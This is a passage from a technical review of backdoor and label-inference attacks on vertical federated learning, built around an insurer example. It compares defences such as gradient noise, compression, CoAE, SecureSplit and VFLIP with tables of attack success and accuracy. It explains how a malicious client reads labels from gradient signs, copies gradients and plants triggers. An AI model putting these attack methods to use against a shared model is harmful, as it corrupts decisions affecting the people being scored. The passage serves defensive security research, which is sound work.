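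Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested compressed embeddings under a backdoor attack, but they compressed them with a random projection, which mixes all the entries into a shorter vector. One in ten clients was malicious, adding a small trigger and false labels to 30% of its images. The server could still identify the malicious clients when the vectors were a sixteenth of their original length. Detection failed when the clients' data was very uneven, with or without compression. The experiment did not measure how often the trigger worked.

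## Noise, rounding and sparsification applied to the gradients sent back

The insurer can also add noise to the gradients it returns during training, round them, or drop their smaller entries. Many published tests change only the gradients, not the embeddings.

Most trigger attacks rely on the gradients to find samples from the target class. If the insurer distorts the gradients enough to prevent this, the wearable maker adds its trigger to the wrong people's data, and the server may never learn to link the trigger with approval. Many tests of these defences come from privacy research, where the attacker's goal is to learn the labels themselves.

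### Why a gradient reveals a label

In the two-class example, the direction of the gradient (p − y)w gives the label away. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, give the rule for any number of classes. They consider a server with no trainable top model. Each client sends one number per class, and the server adds these up to get totals h₁, h₂ and so on. It turns the totals into probabilities pⱼ with the softmax function and calculates the cross-entropy loss. The gradient for class j is then

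∂L/∂hⱼ = pⱼ − 1 if j is the true class, and pⱼ otherwise

Suppose the model gives an applicant probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for the risk bands A to D, and the insurer's label is B. The client receives the gradient (0.5, −0.8, 0.2, 0.1). Only the entry for the true class is negative, so the client can read the label from the signs.

A trainable top model makes the label harder to infer from the gradient. If the top model is a single layer with weight matrix W, the client receives Wᵀ(p − y), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The entries of this gradient no longer correspond to classes. But early in training, the model predicts roughly the same probabilities for every example, so the gradient's direction depends almost entirely on the label. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found that gradients separate the classes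 well only at that stage.

The formula shows that both the length and the direction of a gradient carry label information. Some attacks use the direction, so a defence that hid only the lengths would not stop them. Bai and colleagues argue that only the length carries label information, but that describes their own test in VILLAIN, which compares lengths.

Encryption does not prevent label leakage either. With homomorphic encryption, which lets parties calculate with numbers they cannot read, the client sees only the gradient for its own model's parameters, averaged over a batch. If the last layer of its model has M inputs, this average gives M equations for each class, with the gradients of the B samples in the batch as unknowns. When B is no larger than M and the equations are independent enough, the client can solve for every gradient and read the labels as before. For larger batches,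 Liu, Zou and colleagues use a method they call gradient inversion, which searches for a set of labels that would reproduce the average. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 97.7% of the labels in batches of 128 and 89.3% in batches of 2,048.

The client's own model is another source of leakage. In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note that training teaches the bottom model to produce embeddings that predict the label. In their passive attack, the client trains honestly, adds a final layer to its bottom model, and fits it with a few labelled examples. With 70 examples, this reached an F1 score of 0.76 on a medical image dataset with tens of thousands of training samples. In the active version, the client also enlarges its own model updates during training, so that the shared model relies more on the client's bottom model.

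In the passive attack, the client never inspects the gradients, so the server can hinder the attack only by sending gradients that train a worse bottom model. This also harms the server, which brought in the client for its features.

### Four ways to alter the gradient

The first method borrows from differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a standard way to train a model with differential privacy. The server shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C and adds noise. Gradient compression applies top-k sparsification to the gradient. Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning (PPDL), which Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov proposed in 2015, adds noise and then keeps only a fraction of the entries. DiscreteSGD sorts the entries into bins and sends one value for each bin.

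The table applies these methods to two people from the insurance example: the rejected applicant, and a customer with the label "approve" and a score of +1.30. It uses C = 1, the noise n = (0.2, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1), a mask m that keeps the two largest entries, and bins 0.1 apart. A real server would draw new noise each time.

| Method | What the server sends | Label "reject" | Label "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
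| No defence | g | (0.13, 0.27, 0.13, 0.27) | (−0.11, −0.21, −0.11, −0.21) |
| Clipping and noise | g / max(1, ‖g‖/C) + n | (0.33, −0.03, 0.03, 0.37) | (0.09, −0.51, −0.21, −0.11) |
| Gradient compression | m ⊙ g | (0, 0.27, 0, 0.27) | (0, −0.21, 0, −0.21) |
| PPDL | m ⊙ (g + n) | (0.33, 0, 0, 0.37) | (0, −0.51, −0.21, 0) |
| DiscreteSGD | The nearest allowed value for each entry of g | (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3) | (−0.1, −0.2, −0.1, −0.2) |

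Compression and binning preserve the signs of the gradient entries, so the attacker can still easily tell the two people apart. Without a trainable top model, compression even makes the label easier to read. The entries sum to zero and only the label's entry is negative, so its magnitude equals that of all the others combined, and top-k always keeps it. With k = 1, the client in the four-band example would receive (0, −0.8, 0, 0).

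Clipping changes neither gradient here because both are shorter than 1. With C = 0.2, clipping would shorten both to length 0.2 and VILLAIN's comparison of lengths would fail, but the gradients would still point in opposite directions.

Noise hides both length and direction, but the attacker can average it away. The rejected applicant's gradient has length 0.43. Suppose the attacker has worked out the line along which the gradients lie and guesses the label from which side each noisy gradient falls on. With σ = 1, the attacker guesses this applicant's label correctly 66% of the time from a single gradient. Averaging 25 gradients from successive passes through the data would raise this to 98% if the true gradient stayed the same. In practice the true gradient shrinks as the model improves, so the attacker would do less well. A strict differential-privacy budget requires more noise when the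 server sends more gradients.

Honest training also averages the noise, because each update pools a whole batch. A batch of 128 people reduces the noise by a factor of about 11, so moderate noise should harm a guess about one person more than it harms the model. This is the best argument for adding noise to gradients, but it doesn't apply to the passive attack, which benefits from the same averaging.

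### Tests against label inference

Fu and colleagues tested all four methods. They concluded that some could stop an attacker who reads labels directly from gradient signs, but that none was effective against their passive and active attacks.

Liu, Zou and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10. The client held half of each image, and the party with the labels held the other half. Each cell gives the share of labels the attacker inferred correctly, then main-task accuracy. Random guessing would get 10% of the labels right. The passive attacker knew 40 labels, and gradient inversion used batches of 2,048.

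| Defence | Passive attack | Reading signs directly | Gradient inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% / 81.1% | 100.0% / 83.1% | 89.3% / 81.5% |
| Laplace noise | 30.6% / 51.7% | 49.1% / 83.2% | 14.4% / 46.9% |
| Gradient compression | 37.0% / 54.3% | 0.6% / 10.0% | 87.4% / 18.2% |
| PPDL | 44.7% / 68.7% | 38.9% / 82.6% | 17.7% / 59.2% |
| DiscreteSGD, 12 bins | 25.2% / 67.1% | 94.0% / 74.7% | 89.0% / 71.1% |
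| CoAE | 64.2% / 79.7% | 0.0% / 80.5% | 24.7% / 80.3% |
| CoAE with DiscreteSGD | 28.0% / 73.7% | 0.0% / 79.5% | 6.0% / 72.5% |

Noise and PPDL did well against the attacker who reads signs, though neither brought the attacker's accuracy close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Noise halved the attacker's accuracy without lowering the model's. PPDL reduced the attacker's accuracy slightly more but lowered the model's by half a percentage point. In the test of the passive attack, the same noise setting lowered the model's accuracy by 29 points. The two tests used different architectures, so the noise was probably much larger relative to the gradients in one than in the other.

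In the same column, the attacker's accuracy under compression was only 0.6%, but the model itself was no better than chance. The low figure also seems inconsistent with the formula, since top-k should keep the entry that reveals the label. This test is weak evidence that compression hides labels, particularly because gradient inversion still recovered 87.4% of them under compression, while the model's accuracy fell to 18.2%.

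DiscreteSGD worked best against the passive attack and worst against the sign-reading attack. Liu, Zou and colleagues attribute the second result to DiscreteSGD keeping the gradients' signs so that the model can still learn.

The defence worked against the passive attack but lowered accuracy by 14 points. That may be a large part of what the client contributed, because the label holder could still learn from its own half of each image. Judging the loss properly would require knowing the model's accuracy without the client.

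The paper proposes CoAE (confusional autoencoder), in which the server trains a small network to turn each true label into a mixture of false ones, trains the shared model on the false labels, and decodes its predictions afterwards. CoAE gave a better trade-off than noise or compression except against the passive attack, which it barely affected. The attacker's accuracy of 0% partly reflects the design, since the false labels differ from the true ones. CoAE has to spread each class over several others, because if it only swapped the labels, an attacker could still group samples by class. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that backdoor attacks succeed in that case.

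In *ExPLoit*, Kariyappa and Qureshi tested noise against a stronger attacker, a client that holds all the features. The client records its embeddings and gradients, then trains a substitute top model and guessed labels together until they reproduce the recorded gradients. Without a defence, the attack recovered more than 99% of the labels on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

As a defence, Kariyappa and Qureshi clipped each gradient to length 1 and added Gaussian noise. This cut label leakage by 51.8% and test accuracy by 2.26% on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, it cut leakage by 79% and accuracy by 38%. The attacker still guessed the label correctly about 48% of the time on FashionMNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for random guessing. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest that accuracy falls less on simpler datasets because they can tolerate a poorly trained bottom model.

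### Copying a gradient without reading it

In gradient replacement, the client copies the gradient of a known target-class sample without inferring anything from it. Liu, Zou and colleagues show that this works even when the gradient is encrypted, because the client can copy and enlarge it without decrypting it.

This attacker is not trying to infer labels, so using noise to hide them does not help. The copied gradient is noisy, but on average it still moves the bottom model in the direction the attacker wants. Compression removes entries from the copy but keeps the largest ones.

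One study tested two defences: clipping gradients to length 0.2 and then adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.1, and compression that dropped 99% to 99.9% of the gradient. Compression was the worse defence, leaving attack success high and main-task accuracy low. Noise could lower attack success, but only with a large loss of accuracy. CoAE achieved similar protection while keeping accuracy high.

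Results were similar on CIFAR-100 when three clients worked together, each adding a one-pixel trigger to its part of the image. The CIFAR tests used only 20 test images with the trigger, so one image changes the success rate by five percentage points. The results can therefore show only large differences between defences.

### VILLAIN with altered gradients

Bai and colleagues tested three of these methods against VILLAIN's label inference. They measured what share of the samples the attacker assigned to the target class really belonged there. Each cell gives this share, followed by main-task accuracy. All three datasets have ten classes.

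| Defence | Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | ε = 10 | 98.2% / 95.6% | 96.4% / 75.8% | 89.4% / 66.2% |
| DP-SGD | ε = 5 | 94.8% / 96.6% | 91.2% / 64.1% | 85.2% / 61.9% |
| DP-SGD | ε = 1 | 87.7% / 84.3% | 68.4% / 53.8% | 66.3% / 46.7% |
| DP-SGD | ε = 0.5 | 76.1% / 68.1% | 20.9% / 26.5% | 18.5% / 21.1% |
| DP-SGD | ε = 0.1 | 12.9% / 17.6% | 10.6% / 8.0% | 13.2% / 9.6% |
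| Compression | All entries kept | 100.0% / 97.8% | 95.3% / 77.1% | 92.6% / 67.9% |
| Compression | 50% kept | 92.6% / 87.7% | 86.7% / 66.4% | 77.8% / 53.7% |
| Compression | 30% kept | 86.8% / 73.2% | 80.5% / 52.0% | 62.3% / 41.6% |
| Compression | 15% kept | 20.7% / 24.7% | 17.1% / 15.1% | 10.6% / 16.4% |
| PPDL | All entries kept | 100.0% / 94.5% | 96.6% / 76.9% | 92.8% / 69.9% |
| PPDL | 80% kept | 92.6% / 92.6% | 90.9% / 69.1% | 87.6% / 70.5% |
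| PPDL | 50% kept | 72.4% / 63.1% | 64.7% / 53.9% | 53.0% / 60.6% |
| PPDL | 30% kept | 23.3% / 12.6% | 15.0% / 17.6% | 13.7% / 13.4% |

Label inference still worked well when ε was above 1. Smaller values stopped it, but the model also stopped working at about the same ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 5, the model had already lost about 13 points of accuracy, while the attacker still inferred 91% of labels correctly.

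Compressing the gradients was no better as a defence. With 30% of the entries left, the attacker's label guesses were still right 80.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the model's accuracy had fallen by 25 points. Bai and colleagues explain that the large entries carry most of the label information.

The most favourable result came from PPDL on ImageNette with half the gradient entries kept, which lowered label-inference accuracy by 40 points and main-task accuracy by nine. On MNIST, the same setting lowered main-task accuracy by 31 points.

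The loss of accuracy under compression in VILLAIN's tests is surprisingly large. In one of Zheng and colleagues' top-k tests, accuracy fell by only five points even though the client received gradients for 13 of 128 entries. The two experiments differ in many ways, including how they choose the entries, but the top-k result shows that compressing gradients need not reduce accuracy much. Better training might reduce the loss of accuracy in VILLAIN's tests, although it might also give the attacker better gradients.

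These tests do not include attack success rates. Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of what they might have been. Bai and colleagues combined an additive trigger with four ways of inferring labels, again with two clients that each held half the features:

| Label inference on CIFAR-10 | Share of chosen samples in the target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ExPLoit | 19.0% | 16.9% |
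| Passive attack of Fu and colleagues | 68.1% | 79.0% |
| Active attack of Fu and colleagues | 76.4% | 85.0% |
| VILLAIN's own method | 96.1% | 98.7% |

If the same relationship held with noisy gradients, ε = 1 would leave an ASR of nearly 80% while reducing main-task accuracy to 54%. At ε = 0.5, the ASR might fall to around 17%, but main-task accuracy would fall to about 25%. These estimates are loose, because noise also changes the bottom model and so the embeddings that carry the trigger. Still, they suggest that the server has to push label inference well below 70% before it gains much protection.

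Strong noise could also explain why gradient noise worked well against VILLAIN in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, but the usefulness of this defence depends on how much accuracy is left.

### An attacker who trains honestly

The triggerless attack of Liu, Lou and colleagues is harder to stop with any defence that works on gradients, because the client trains honestly. They compared it with three attacks that use triggers: VILLAIN, BASL and the BadVFL of Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro. BASL builds its trigger from a cluster of similar embeddings. Xuan and colleagues used the name BadVFL for a different attack.

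The tests of clipping, compression and differential privacy used a two-party setting, apparently a server with only the labels and one client with all the features. One reason was that the trigger attacks hardly worked with more clients, as these success rates without a defence show. The last two columns are for four clients.

| Attack | MNIST, one client | CIFAR-10, one client | MNIST, four | CIFAR-10, four |
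|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 98.7% | 99.4% | 1.9% | 7.9% |
| BadVFL | 94.9% | 100.0% | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| BASL | 70.2% | 15.8% | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| Triggerless | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 85.1% |

The setting favours the attacker, who supplies everything the top model sees. A defence that fails here might still help where honest clients supply most of the input. BASL is also a poor test on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, because its success rates there (9.5% on CINIC-10) are close to the 10% expected from an attack that does nothing, which leaves little for a defence to reduce.

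Compression was effective against VILLAIN and BASL, although it seemed to need a high compression rate. Clipping gradually weakened BASL but had no consistent effect on the other two trigger attacks. Liu, Lou and colleagues describe compression's effect on accuracy as marginal, whereas Bai and colleagues found large losses. If Liu, Lou and colleagues are right, compression comes closer than the other methods to defending against triggers with little loss of accuracy, at least when there is one client.

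It is less clear that compression worked by hiding labels. With one client on CIFAR-10 and no defence, VILLAIN's label inference was only 21.6% accurate, yet the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time. With four clients, label inference was about as poor, but the attack failed. Poor label inference therefore cannot fully explain that failure, and the attacker's share of the input must matter a great deal. A server with a single client may also gain little by disrupting label inference.

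None of the three methods was very effective against the triggerless attack, which relies on the same well-trained bottom model as the server. Differential privacy weakened the attack somewhat by making the embeddings less distinct, but Liu, Lou and colleagues report that longer training could make up for this.

They also tested the attack with four clients against CoAE and Marvell, a method that chooses the noise in the gradients to hide as much label information as possible for a given loss of performance:

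| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR with Marvell | ASR with CoAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0% | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 86.1% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 77.5% | 84.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.5% | 80.5% | 88.6% |

Marvell lowered the average on every dataset, by between 5 and 14 points. Most of these differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which ranged from 4 to 19 points. Liu, Zou and colleagues had tested Marvell only on two-class tasks because it supports only those, so the ten-class version here must be an adaptation.

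Another of their experiments shows that this attacker can be stopped through training if its bottom model barely learns. They gave the three honest clients on CIFAR-10 a learning rate of 1 and varied the attacker's. The ASR was 85.1% when the attacker's rate was also 1, 37.7% at 0.1 and 2.5% at 0.01.

The server could try to create this situation by returning very small gradients, but the client controls its own learning rate and can raise it to compensate. When the honest clients used a rate of 0.01, raising the attacker's rate from 0.01 to 1 increased the ASR from 50.6% to 98.0%. The client cannot undo noise or missing entries so easily, but if these keep its bottom model from learning, its features are of no use to the insurer either.

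Altering gradients is therefore most promising against a client that must infer labels before it can poison the training data and supplies only part of the top model's input. It can also disrupt gradient replacement, but this considerably reduces accuracy. It offers no such protection against LMP and PMP, which start with known labels, or against replay, generation and VTarbel, which can be launched after the client has trained honestly.

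## Detecting and repairing manipulated embeddings

Noise, rounding and sparsification change every embedding, manipulated or not. The server can instead look for suspicious embeddings and remove or rebuild only those. In their designers' tests, these methods reduced attack success far more than noise did, often to below 10%. But they rely on conditions that noise and rounding do not need, and some of those conditions would not hold in the insurance example.

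### How SecureSplit filters training samples

SecureSplit, the defence by Dou and colleagues, runs in every training round. The server joins the clients' embeddings for each person as usual, then decides which of the joined vectors to train on. When it rejects a vector, it loses that training sample but does not exclude any client.

The server first compresses the joined vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, which keeps neighbouring points close together. This is meant to discard dimensions that carry mostly noise. The server then applies a polynomial transformation, which uses squares and products of the compressed coordinates to exaggerate gaps. For example, points at 1 and 3 are 2 apart, but their squares are 8 apart.

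Next, the server takes the median of each expanded coordinate to get a central point. A few extreme samples can drag an average a long way but hardly move a median. The server finds the smallest radius R around this point that covers at least half the samples, then enlarges it:

R_adp = R × (1 + 1/(α + σ))

Here σ is the variance of the expanded vectors and α is a constant, 1.5 by default. The server trains only on samples within R_adp of the centre. Poisoned samples tend to increase the variance, so the server enlarges the radius less when it may be under attack.

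Suppose ten samples lie 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 4.0 from the centre, and only the last is poisoned. R is 1.0. If σ is 1, the enlarged radius is 1.4, and the server drops the poisoned sample and the honest one at 1.5. If σ is 0.2, the enlarged radius is 1.59, and the server drops only the poisoned sample.

The compression and the expansion both seem to matter. Under VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, filtering the original vectors left an ASR of 61% to 67%, and filtering the compressed ones left about 50%. Adding the expansion reduced the ASR to 4% with the plain radius and 6% with the enlarged one. Enlarging the radius raised accuracy from 82% to 85%.

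The filter does not use the labels, although the server has them during training. If the insurer approved only a tenth of its past applicants, the embeddings of those approved might all lie far from the centre, and the filter might flag them as poisoned. Dou and colleagues tested the filter only on ten-class image datasets, where no class is so much rarer than the others.

### SecureSplit compared with noise

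SecureSplit's main experiment had four clients, including a malicious one that poisoned 1% of the embeddings, starting in round 80 of 120. The attacks tested included VILLAIN, Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL, and two that replace whole embeddings with a trigger. Of these two, the "Fu" attack infers labels first, while the "He" attack starts with a few known target-class samples. An adaptive attack searches for the largest trigger that still passes SecureSplit's filter.

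The table lists ASR, then main-task accuracy, on CIFAR-10. Trimmed mean drops extreme values, Multi-Krum keeps vectors that are close to their neighbours, and HDBSCAN finds clusters. The two pruning methods delete weights from the top model.

| Defence | VILLAIN | Fu | BadVFL | He | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% / 84% | 72% / 82% | 47% / 80% | 72% / 83% | 79% / 83% |
| Trimmed mean | 57% / 83% | 62% / 74% | 40% / 77% | 60% / 78% | 72% / 74% |
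| Multi-Krum | 48% / 77% | 65% / 67% | 34% / 64% | 58% / 70% | 55% / 71% |
| HDBSCAN | 55% / 82% | 66% / 75% | 44% / 80% | 69% / 80% | 72% / 77% |
| Differential privacy | 57% / 83% | 48% / 82% | 35% / 82% | 62% / 82% | 66% / 80% |
| Model pruning | 67% / 80% | 48% / 82% | 42% / 80% | 66% / 74% | 69% / 75% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 48% / 82% | 33% / 80% | 30% / 78% | 57% / 77% | 58% / 79% |
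| VFLIP | 17% / 76% | 9% / 74% | 13% / 76% | 9% / 73% | 15% / 76% |
| SecureSplit | 6% / 85% | 5% / 85% | 4% / 85% | 7% / 83% | 8% / 87% |

Under the VILLAIN attack, differential privacy reduced accuracy by only one point, but the attack success rate was still 57%. Results on the other datasets were similar. Each cell below shows the change from no defence to differential privacy.

| Attack | MNIST ASR | MNIST accuracy | CINIC-10 ASR | CINIC-10 accuracy | ImageNette ASR | ImageNette accuracy |
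|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 92 → 72% | 97 → 96% | 73 → 61% | 65 → 63% | 77 → 57% | 71 → 68% |
| Fu | 94 → 92% | 97 → 95% | 67 → 38% | 62 → 66% | 72 → 50% | 68 → 66% |
| BadVFL | 70 → 35% | 94 → 96% | 46 → 43% | 67 → 66% | 43 → 57% | 64 → 71% |
| He | 89 → 51% | 93 → 94% | 70 → 49% | 63 → 64% | 65 → 48% | 70 → 71% |
| Adaptive | 94 → 94% | 94 → 90% | 78 → 70% | 65 → 65% | 78 → 59% | 73 → 69% |

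The average attack success rate over all 20 combinations of attack and dataset fell from 73% to 57%, and average accuracy fell by 0.3 points. With SecureSplit, the attack success rate was between 2% and 9% in every combination.

The server added this noise to the joined embeddings during training, but the appendix doesn't give the standard deviation, clipping limit or ε. The tiny loss of accuracy suggests that the noise was weak. Stronger noise might have stopped more attacks but reduced accuracy further. The results therefore show that one unknown amount of noise was mostly ineffective, but not how the trade-off between protection and accuracy changes with more noise.

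Dou and colleagues report no baseline ASR and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a few points mean little. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy is also surprisingly high for the small fully connected bottom models they describe. Cho and colleagues reached only 77% with VGG19, a much stronger image network.

With eight clients, three of them malicious, SecureSplit still limited the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 to 4% for VILLAIN and 14% for the adaptive attack. With differential privacy, ASRs ranged from 82% to 94% across the five attacks.

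### Rebuilding one client's embedding from the others

VFLIP works at prediction time. Its autoencoder learns from the embeddings that clients sent in the last pass of training. The server hides one client's embedding and trains the autoencoder to reconstruct it from either all the other clients' embeddings or just one of them.

When a new applicant arrives, the server predicts each client's embedding from each of the others. If the real embedding is too far from a prediction, that counts as one vote against the embedding. The limit for this distance is the average training error plus 2 or 2.5 standard deviations. With N clients, the server discards any embedding that gets more than N/2 votes, then uses the autoencoder to rebuild the full set of embeddings from those that remain.

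The method exploits a weakness of backdoor attacks. During training, the trigger appears mostly on people in the target class. At prediction time, the attacker adds it for someone in another class, so it appears alongside honest embeddings that it rarely accompanied during training.

Cho and colleagues also tested adding noise to the embeddings and, with DP-SGD, to the gradients. They raised the embedding noise as far as they could while roughly maintaining accuracy, and chose the lowest ε at which DP-SGD still trained stably. The table shows ASR followed by accuracy under VILLAIN, where one of the four clients is an attacker and has to infer the labels.

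| Dataset | No defence | Noise on embeddings | DP-SGD | VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.0% / 76.8% | 83.0% / 73.2% | 20.4% / 75.0% | 3.2% / 75.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 75.7% / 63.7% | 70.4% / 60.9% | 11.5% / 63.1% | 3.7% / 62.3% |
| Imagenette | 96.7% / 74.1% | 96.5% / 71.3% | 23.8% / 73.8% | 2.9% / 71.6% |
| NUS-WIDE | 89.3% / 83.7% | 88.8% / 81.2% | 23.7% / 83.2% | 7.7% / 81.4% |
| Bank marketing | 46.0% / 94.4% | 44.9% / 90.2% | 52.6% / 92.8% | 5.6% / 91.1% |

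Adding noise to the embeddings lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 4.2 points and hardly reduced the attack success rate. Adding noise to the gradients worked much better on the first four datasets. On CINIC-10, it removed most of the attack's effect and lowered accuracy by about half a point, one of the best results for any simple defence.

That success probably depended on disrupting label inference. When the attacker already knew the labels, VILLAIN's ASR was between 56% and 97% under DP-SGD, while VFLIP kept it below 10%. This attacker also poisoned more samples and started earlier, so knowing the labels may not be the only reason the ASR was higher. With Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL, the ASR stayed about the same or rose under DP-SGD on the three image datasets, even though the attacker had to infer labels.

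An attacker who knows about VFLIP can add its trigger to other classes during the last pass of training, so that the autoencoder learns to treat the trigger as normal. Cho and colleagues found that this slightly raised the attack success rate under VFLIP but greatly weakened the backdoor.

### Filtering by class, and replacing samples

*A GAN-based data poisoning framework against anomaly detection in vertical federated learning* (Chen, Zan and colleagues, 2024) uses an autoencoder to clean the training data. The server groups the joined embeddings by true label, measures the autoencoder's reconstruction error for each one, and drops those whose error exceeds the limit for their class. Unlike SecureSplit, this method does not penalise a class for being unusual.

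The experiments used two clients, one of which poisoned 20% of its data to make the model less accurate. On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN's poisoning lowered the F1 score from 0.945 to 0.826, and filtering raised it to 0.899. The filter recovered about 60% of the loss on CIFAR-10 and somewhat less than half on MNIST and CIFAR-100. The experiments did not measure how often a trigger worked.

*HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) replaces suspicious samples in split federated learning, where clients hold data on different people and also send labels. The server links each embedding to its nearest neighbours, because poisoned embeddings tend to form tight groups with few links to honest ones. It then trains a generator on the embeddings that look clean and uses it to produce substitutes. A second network checks that each substitute fits its label.

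With two malicious clients out of ten on MNIST, an attack on both the raw data and the embeddings cut accuracy to 9.2%. Accuracy was 93.9% with HealSplit, close to the 96.9% without an attack, but only 9.4% with SparseFed, which applies top-k to combined updates. However, manipulating the embeddings alone did not lower accuracy, even without a defence, and Xie and Lyu do not report ASRs, so their results provide little evidence about targeted manipulation of embeddings.

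### Clients trained one after another

In sequential split learning, each client starts from the previous client's model, so a backdoor can pass from one client to the next. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) has the server inspect how each client changed the server's layers. The server compares these changes across clients by their low-frequency patterns and by a measure of how the parameters rotated. It keeps a client's update only if it resembles the majority on both measures, and otherwise returns to the latest model that does.

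With two malicious clients out of ten, SafeSplit cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0.3%, while accuracy fell from 66.6% to 66.4%. For a trigger based on image content, the ASR fell from 59.3% to zero and accuracy fell by about four points. Dou and colleagues got worse results from SafeSplit in a similar setting, with ASRs of 15% to 32% on four datasets, compared with 4% to 8% for an adapted version of SecureSplit.

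SafeSplit needs more than half the clients to be honest. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by making each client inspect its own part of the model. The client receives several earlier versions, adds its own, and discards the one that looks most suspicious. It then sends the server a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the check correctly, which doesn't reveal the model. ZORRO kept the attack success rate below 6% and took less than 10 seconds for client models with a million parameters.

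Neither method suits the insurer, because both compare successive versions of one model, whereas the wearable maker and the health centre train different models at the same time on different features.

### When the assumptions fail

SecureSplit needs most of the training samples to be unpoisoned, which is different from needing most clients to be honest. With ten equally common classes, an attacker who adds triggers only to the target class can poison at most 10% of the samples. But if the insurer approved 60% of past applicants, an attacker who could identify them could add the trigger to more than half of the training data, and the median would no longer represent unpoisoned samples.

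When samples are sorted by class, poisoned samples can more easily outnumber clean ones in the target class. With ten equal classes and all the poisoned samples in the target class, poisoning 1% of the dataset poisons 10% of that class, and poisoning 6% poisons 60% of it. Chen and colleagues found that their filter weakened as the share of poisoned data grew.

Zhao and colleagues object that the specialised defences they reviewed, including VFLIP, all depend explicitly or implicitly on clean reference embeddings. VFLIP can learn from poisoned data, but only if the trigger was rare outside the target class, which the server cannot easily check.

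VFLIP also needs the clients' embeddings to predict one another. Embeddings of two parts of the same photograph usually do, but the insurer wants both clients' data because they contain different information. If health records reveal little about someone's activity, prediction errors will be large even for honest embeddings, and a manipulated one may not stand out. Rebuilding it from the health centre's data would also discard any information that only the wearable maker had. This may be one reason VFLIP did much worse in Zhao and colleagues' August 2026 benchmark, which used more realistic divisions of data.

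VFLIP's vote cannot remove an embedding when there are only two clients, because each client can receive at most one vote and the server discards an embedding only if it gets more than one. Requiring only one vote would not help much, because a mismatch could count against both clients. VFLIP would still pass both embeddings, including the manipulated one, through its autoencoder. SecureSplit has no such vote, and Dou and colleagues report an ASR of at most 10% for it with two clients on CIFAR-10.

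SecureSplit is weak against a client that trains honestly and manipulates its embeddings only at prediction time. Dou and colleagues describe the filter only for training, when a replay or triggerless attack produces no manipulated embeddings to remove. Running the filter on new applicants would require a batch to compare their embeddings with, and it could still miss a replayed embedding because that embedding is genuine.

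VFLIP is better suited to these attacks because it checks every prediction. With several clients, an "approve" embedding should stand out when the honest clients' embeddings point to rejection, especially if the attacker has amplified it. It would stand out less for a borderline applicant, whose other data already comes close to approval. Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP only against backdoors, so how well it detects these attacks is unknown. VTarbel would be a harder test because it is designed to evade an anomaly detector.

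## The defences compared on the same benchmark

Most defence papers use their own datasets, networks and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues ran nine attacks and eight defences under shared settings in a benchmark called BVBench. Four of the defences are simple: adding noise to the returned gradients, pruning gradients, normalising embeddings and applying dropout to embeddings. On one dataset, two of these brought average attack success close to its baseline while lowering accuracy by about two points or less. None of the four came close to this on the other datasets.

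### The datasets and settings

Researchers often simulate vertical federated learning by cutting CIFAR-10 photographs in half. BVBench uses CIFAR-10 to check its versions of the attacks and adds five datasets whose features divide more naturally between organisations. Two of them, KUHAR and PTB-XL, come from *MARS-VFL*, a 2025 benchmark built because few real datasets are public, owing to privacy concerns.

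| Dataset | Data | Clients | Classes | Samples | Baseline ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Halves of photographs | 2 | 10 | 60,000 | 10% |
| Satellite | Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 | 25% |
| KUHAR | Motion-sensor readings | 2 | 18 | 20,750 | 5.6% |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and patient details | 3 | 5 | 16,244 | 20% |
| Vehicle | Sensor readings of passing vehicles | 2 | 3 | 78,823 | 33.3% |
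| NUSWIDE | Features of web images | 5 | 2 | 269,648 | 50% |

Every model has a two-layer top model and trains for 50 passes through the data with the same optimiser and learning rate. Zhao and colleagues keep these settings fixed because a real server could not tune them for each dataset. They mostly use the published settings for each attack and defence. If a paper's settings vary by dataset, they use its CIFAR-10 values for every dataset. If a paper gives no settings, they run a small search on CIFAR-10.

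### Reading the attack success rate

BVBench averages the ASR over every true class and every possible target, so an attack with no effect scores 1/C for C classes.

An attack can also score 1/C by assigning every input to the same class. Suppose a trigger always puts the insurer's applicants in risk band C, whichever band the attacker wants. The ASR is 100% for band C and zero for the other three, so an attacker who wants band C always succeeds, even though the average is 25%, the same as for an attack that does nothing.

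Something similar seems to have happened on Satellite, where almost every attack worked best when it targeted the largest class. With VFLIP in place, the ASR fell below 10% for three of the four classes but rose for the largest. The average was 30.6%, so the ASR for the largest class must have been above 92%, assuming both results cover the same attacks.

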